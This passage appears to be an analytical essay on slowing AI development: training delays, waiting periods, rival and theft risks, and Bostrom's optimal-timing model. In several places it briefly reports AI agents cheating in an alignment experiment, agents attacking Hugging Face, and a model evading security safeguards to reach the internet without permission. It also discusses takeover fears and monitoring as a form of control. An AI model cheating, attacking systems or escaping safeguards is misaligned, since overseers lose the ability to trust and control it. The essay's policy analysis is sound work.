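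All of this requires AI that is able and willing to help. In the August 2026 experiment by Anthropic and Berkeley researchers, agents made good progress on alignment failures that people already knew how to measure, but they sometimes cheated. Alignment is a poor problem to postpone, because if AI cannot be trusted with it, waiting only uses up the time available for working on it.

### The costs of planning for too early a date

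Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years will see no point in starting a five-year project. If they still expect it within two years every time they reconsider over the next five years, they will keep rejecting a project they could have finished by then. Forethought's examples of work that pays off slowly include supporting junior politicians, teaching students and building up AI safety research in China. Some of this work can't be made up later, since a student who chose another career in 2026 may not be available in 2032.

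A short deadline also tempts people to work at a pace they can't keep up. Suppose somebody does 30% more work than usual for a year, collapses and does nothing for six months, then returns to their usual pace. Their total work stays ahead of a steady colleague's for about 16 months, but after two years they have done 1.8 years of normal work and the colleague has done 2. The extra effort was worthwhile only if the deadline fell within those 16 months.

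The evidence on how much such deadlines harm people is almost all anecdotal. In *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, a discussion of Colbourn's article, one participant who doubted his figures admitted that they might "go fairly crazy" if they earnestly came to believe them. Another replied that wanting to stay sane is a bad reason to reject a forecast. That is true, but a planner still has to consider whether people can work well under the strain. Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that most people recruited to prepare for unlikely early dates will probably look back on years of work that seems wasted.

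He also worried that people who prepare for early AI would lose credibility by sounding too sure of it. They would look silly when it didn't come, and others might then ignore their warnings about a later arrival, which he considered more likely. The AI Futures Project came close to this. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February the group judged progress to be about two-thirds as fast as in its 2025 scenario and now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier again, and Kokotajlo's own median for an Automated Coder shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028. They reminded readers that they had promised to revise their forecasts in both directions. By November the group was again forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

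Forecasting too late a date can also damage credibility. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected slower progress than occurred. The main exceptions were the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and eighteen. An error of that size is small for most purposes, but it is serious for someone whose whole plan ends after twelve months.

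Campaigners can limit the damage from a missed date by giving a probability with the date and saying beforehand what they will do if it passes. A 30% chance of disaster by the end of 2027 would justify a great deal of preparation, even though there would be a 70% chance of no disaster by then. If no disaster had happened, legislators who had heard only "2027" would feel misled in 2028 and would be harder to persuade the next time.

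## Can the time available be lengthened?

Besides planning for several possible arrival dates, people can try to change the timing. They can give up the dangerous research, slow it down, or get protective technology ready sooner.

### Giving up nanotechnology research

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in Wired magazine, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Bill Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He proposed relinquishment, or giving up the most dangerous technologies and the research that leads to them. *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems* (Dixon, 2000) described this as voluntary, while *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2005) called it enforced and global. Joy wanted both voluntary and enforced measures,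 with scientists taking an ethical oath and inspectors checking laboratories much as they might look for biological weapons.

Drexler rejected suppression in 1986, because a country that stopped would let others take the lead, and they might be less careful. Treder agreed that preventing molecular manufacturing everywhere would be almost impossible, since China, Europe and Japan all had nanotechnology programmes and the equipment was getting cheaper. He thought the benefits were an even stronger reason to continue, because the technology might end most poverty and provide safe drinking water. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil also called the development inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and oversight.

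The two sides made different assumptions about verification. Joy thought inspection would be possible, though difficult and intrusive on companies' secrets. Biological weapons were a discouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union had run a huge secret programme after signing the treaty against them. Treder pointed out that nuclear weapons need large industrial plants, which other countries can track, whereas a country with nanofactories could design weapons quietly and produce them overnight.

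Secrecy weakens the case for a ban, but it also weakens the case for Drexler's alternative, in which careful countries build assemblers first and use their lead to develop defences. If the lead is two years and the defences take three, that plan fails, and a country that can't see into its rivals' laboratories doesn't know how long its lead is.

Most of the world then neglected molecular manufacturing for two decades without any treaty, but that is poor evidence that a ban would have worked. Governments doubted that the technology was possible, and they would have learned from a ban that others took it seriously.

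### What companies and governments did about AI in 2026

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so in his view studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

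Two developments changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His essay, which links to an open letter by AI company employees, proposed three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
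- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, and Mother Jones reports that it is giving six METR employees such access.

Governments were slower to act on the pace of development. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel to China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Four days later Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomes the channel and says the accord supports steps like Amodei's embedded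 evaluators. But neither the channel nor the accord limits how fast a company may develop AI.

The companies' own pauses were short or partial. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, but it still released a new flagship model in November. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI saying the pause had a "real competitive cost".

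On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the delay was a precaution, not a response to an incident. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first.

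OpenAI made a different proposal the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds, and OpenAI would raise the limits as safety methods improved. The proposal suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language report. The report adds that OpenAI did not say what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

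The AI Futures Project wants to go much further. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI could take over AI research in 2027, and then called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### How much time the measures would add

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long each measure would delay dangerous AI. The estimates are medians of wide ranges, and they assume each waiting period stays in force as AI research accelerates.

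| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities in general | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3½–5 months |

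Delaying pretraining has little effect because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, so the model they eventually train is better. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates how much this delay slows progress. A waiting period has a larger effect because researchers must build each new model with the help of older AI, which slows the feedback loop.

Even the longest of these delays is well short of Amodei's extra year or two. If the delay grows in proportion to the waiting period, a wait of about seven months would be needed to delay the automation of white-collar work by a year.

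A law could slow development more directly. According to UA.News, Amodei prefers to bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safeguards match. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research and development. The advantage of a cap is that inspectors can measure computing power, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure whether a powerful model is safe enough. But a cap would also hold back useful research unless the law made exceptions.

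### Whether the added time is useful

Delaying a hazard by a year adds a year of safety work only if researchers keep up their usual pace. Suppose a safeguard needs three years of work, the hazard is two years away, and a pause delays it by one. If safety work continues at normal speed during the pause, the safeguard is ready just in time. At half speed, it is six months late. If the pause frees enough people and computing power to double the speed, it is six months early.

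Anthropic is trying to use its delay in this way. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. More engineers can help with security repairs, but they may help less with the hardest part of alignment, where researchers were short of good ideas as well as time.

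The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about AI risk since the 1990s, expects the most productive period for safety work to begin when a system capable of AGI exists but nobody has deployed it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best strategy is to develop AGI quickly and pause briefly before deploying it.

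But a late pause would be harder to keep. The developer would have a system worth an enormous amount of money, rivals would be close behind, and spies would have more to steal. The system might also be dangerous inside the laboratory, before deployment. Lifland and colleagues want to stop before companies build a superhuman AI researcher because they think companies are not on track to align one. Amodei's argument offers some support for an earlier pause. He describes today's models as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into alignment, and if he is right, a pause would be useful even before AGI.

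Outsiders also need a way to tell whether a company has paused. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the new one. The blog still believes the delay was real, because Anthropic had told prospective investors about it in October and could face legal penalties for a false statement. Embedded evaluators could check future pauses better, if the company lets them publish their findings.

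### Rivals and stolen models

The most common objection to a pause is that somebody else will carry on. The danger begins when any developer first creates it, so if only the leader pauses, it can delay the danger by no more than its lead over the next developer. If a leader that is three months ahead stops for a year, the world gains three months and another developer takes the lead. If every American company stops for a year and the nearest foreign rival is nine months behind, the world gains nine months.

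Within the United States, the obvious remedy is a law that applies to every AI company. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Competitors who agreed among themselves to slow down might break antitrust law, and UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law would solve both problems. In the meantime, a company that falls behind may lose less influence than it fears. Amodei says a company can best draw others towards good safety practices when it leads, but he concedes that it can do so to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes that as a reason for Anthropic not to race for first place.

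China is the harder case. Amodei says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep the export controls that limit China's supply of advanced chips. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China. He would pause first, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to keep racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

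This plan uses up some of the American lead before anyone knows whether China will agree. The risk is tolerable if the pause is shorter than the lead and the United States can restart quickly, but it grows with every month of negotiation. The weakness of Amodei's plan is that a slowdown at home will not be enough if alignment takes longer than the lead allows, and he says little about what should happen then.

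Theft could eliminate the lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model's weights. This is mainly an argument for delay, since thieves can't steal a model that hasn't been trained. Anthropic gave protection against theft as a reason for postponing pretraining. But a pause also gives thieves longer to steal existing models and methods, so it helps only if companies improve their security faster than thieves improve their techniques.

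### Unused computing power

A pause might also lead to faster progress once it ends. Suppose a government forbids larger training runs for a year, while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods. If training runs would otherwise have grown fourfold that year, developers could make the whole jump as soon as the ban ended. They would be back on their old schedule, having skipped the intermediate models on which they could have tested their safeguards.

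Lifland estimates that continuing research makes up for more than 90% of the time lost to Anthropic's pretraining delay. Governments could reduce this catching up by limiting research as well as training, and by raising the limits gradually after the pause. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they expected a long pause. UA.News notes that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, whose chief executive disagrees with the calls to slow down. Catching up is a strong objection to a short ban on large training runs, but a much weaker one to a lasting cap on all computing power used for AI development.

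### The lives that delay might cost

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might save many of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He supposes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left without it. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, it lengthens the average life when

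(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This startling figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for safety research that makes a later launch less risky. In a simplified version of his model, waiting another year is worthwhile when

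(fall in risk during the year) / (present chance of success) > (yearly chance of dying).

An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the risk from AI is 20% and a year's research would cut it to 18%, the left side is 2/80, or 2.5%, and waiting just breaks even. Applied continuously, with a starting risk of 50%, the rule gives these results:

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
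|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 5% | About 8 years | 33% |
| 10% | About 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | About 4 years | 3–4% |
| 90% | Under 2 years | 1% |

Bostrom finds the same pattern in his fuller model, where the longest waits are justified when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths that occur meanwhile, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

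The best launch date also depends on other assumptions. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, unless they expect life after superintelligence to be much better, in which case their impatience can favour launching sooner. People who dislike risking their lives should also wait longer. The old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy. If another medical advance was about to slow ageing, most people could wait much longer, perhaps 50 years in one of Bostrom's examples. He also considers safety tests, which would let developers launch early or hold back depending on the results, provided the people in charge are willing to act on them.

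The model's constant death rate of 2.5% a year is more than three times the expected rate over the next year or two, so it overstates how many people would die during a short delay. About 62 million people die each year, only about 0.75% of the world's population, because most people alive today will die decades from now. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

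The most important assumption is that only people alive now count. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that Bostrom left out the analysis that would give priority to reducing existential risk, and that a final judgement would have to consider other factors too. If humanity's long-term survival is what matters, the main danger of waiting is that some other disaster destroys civilisation first, rather than that individuals die in the meantime. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 0.1% a year and research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year. The same rule then gives a wait of about 38 years instead of 9, with launch when the risk is below 1%.

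The mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent in the present circumstances. But Bostrom's paper often recommends a pause of months or a few years once AGI is possible. It also assumes that somebody can choose the launch date. If competition makes the pause impossible, the safety work meant to happen during it won't get done. Developing AGI quickly then becomes much more dangerous, and Bostrom's case for speed is weaker.

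### Speeding up protection instead

People can speed up protective technology instead of slowing dangerous technology, an approach known as differential technological development. Finishing a safeguard a year early helps as much as delaying the hazard by a year, and often requires no agreement with rivals. A company can improve its security or fund alignment research even if nobody else does. This approach also doesn't delay new medicines.

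Speeding up protective work sometimes speeds up the dangerous technology too. Drexler's shields against replicators, for example, could not come before assemblers. Learning from human feedback began as alignment research, but it also made language models far more useful and helped turn them into popular products. An AI that finds flaws in software can help attackers exploit them as well as help defenders repair them.

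Faster AI can also undermine existing protections. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that unreleased Claude models helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics behind two major standards for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. This shows how AI could shorten the time an early safeguard stays reliable, though the article does not say that the encryption has failed.

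Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* summarises a similar approach for AI itself, suggested by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI. People would use monitoring and control to keep aligned AI systems ahead of misaligned ones, so that the misaligned systems never became powerful enough to endanger the world. This would require a cap on the rate of progress, which may mean a slowdown, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce the cap.

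A waiting period combines the two approaches. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts alignment, security and other safety work, so safety researchers can use each new model two weeks before capabilities researchers can. Extending the wait to 60 to 90 days would create a small version of the productive pause that Bostrom recommends. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Even an honest company would find it difficult to separate safety work from capabilities work, because a method that makes a model more reliable usually makes it more capable too. An outside evaluator could review the doubtful cases, and a law could require every developer to apply the same definition.
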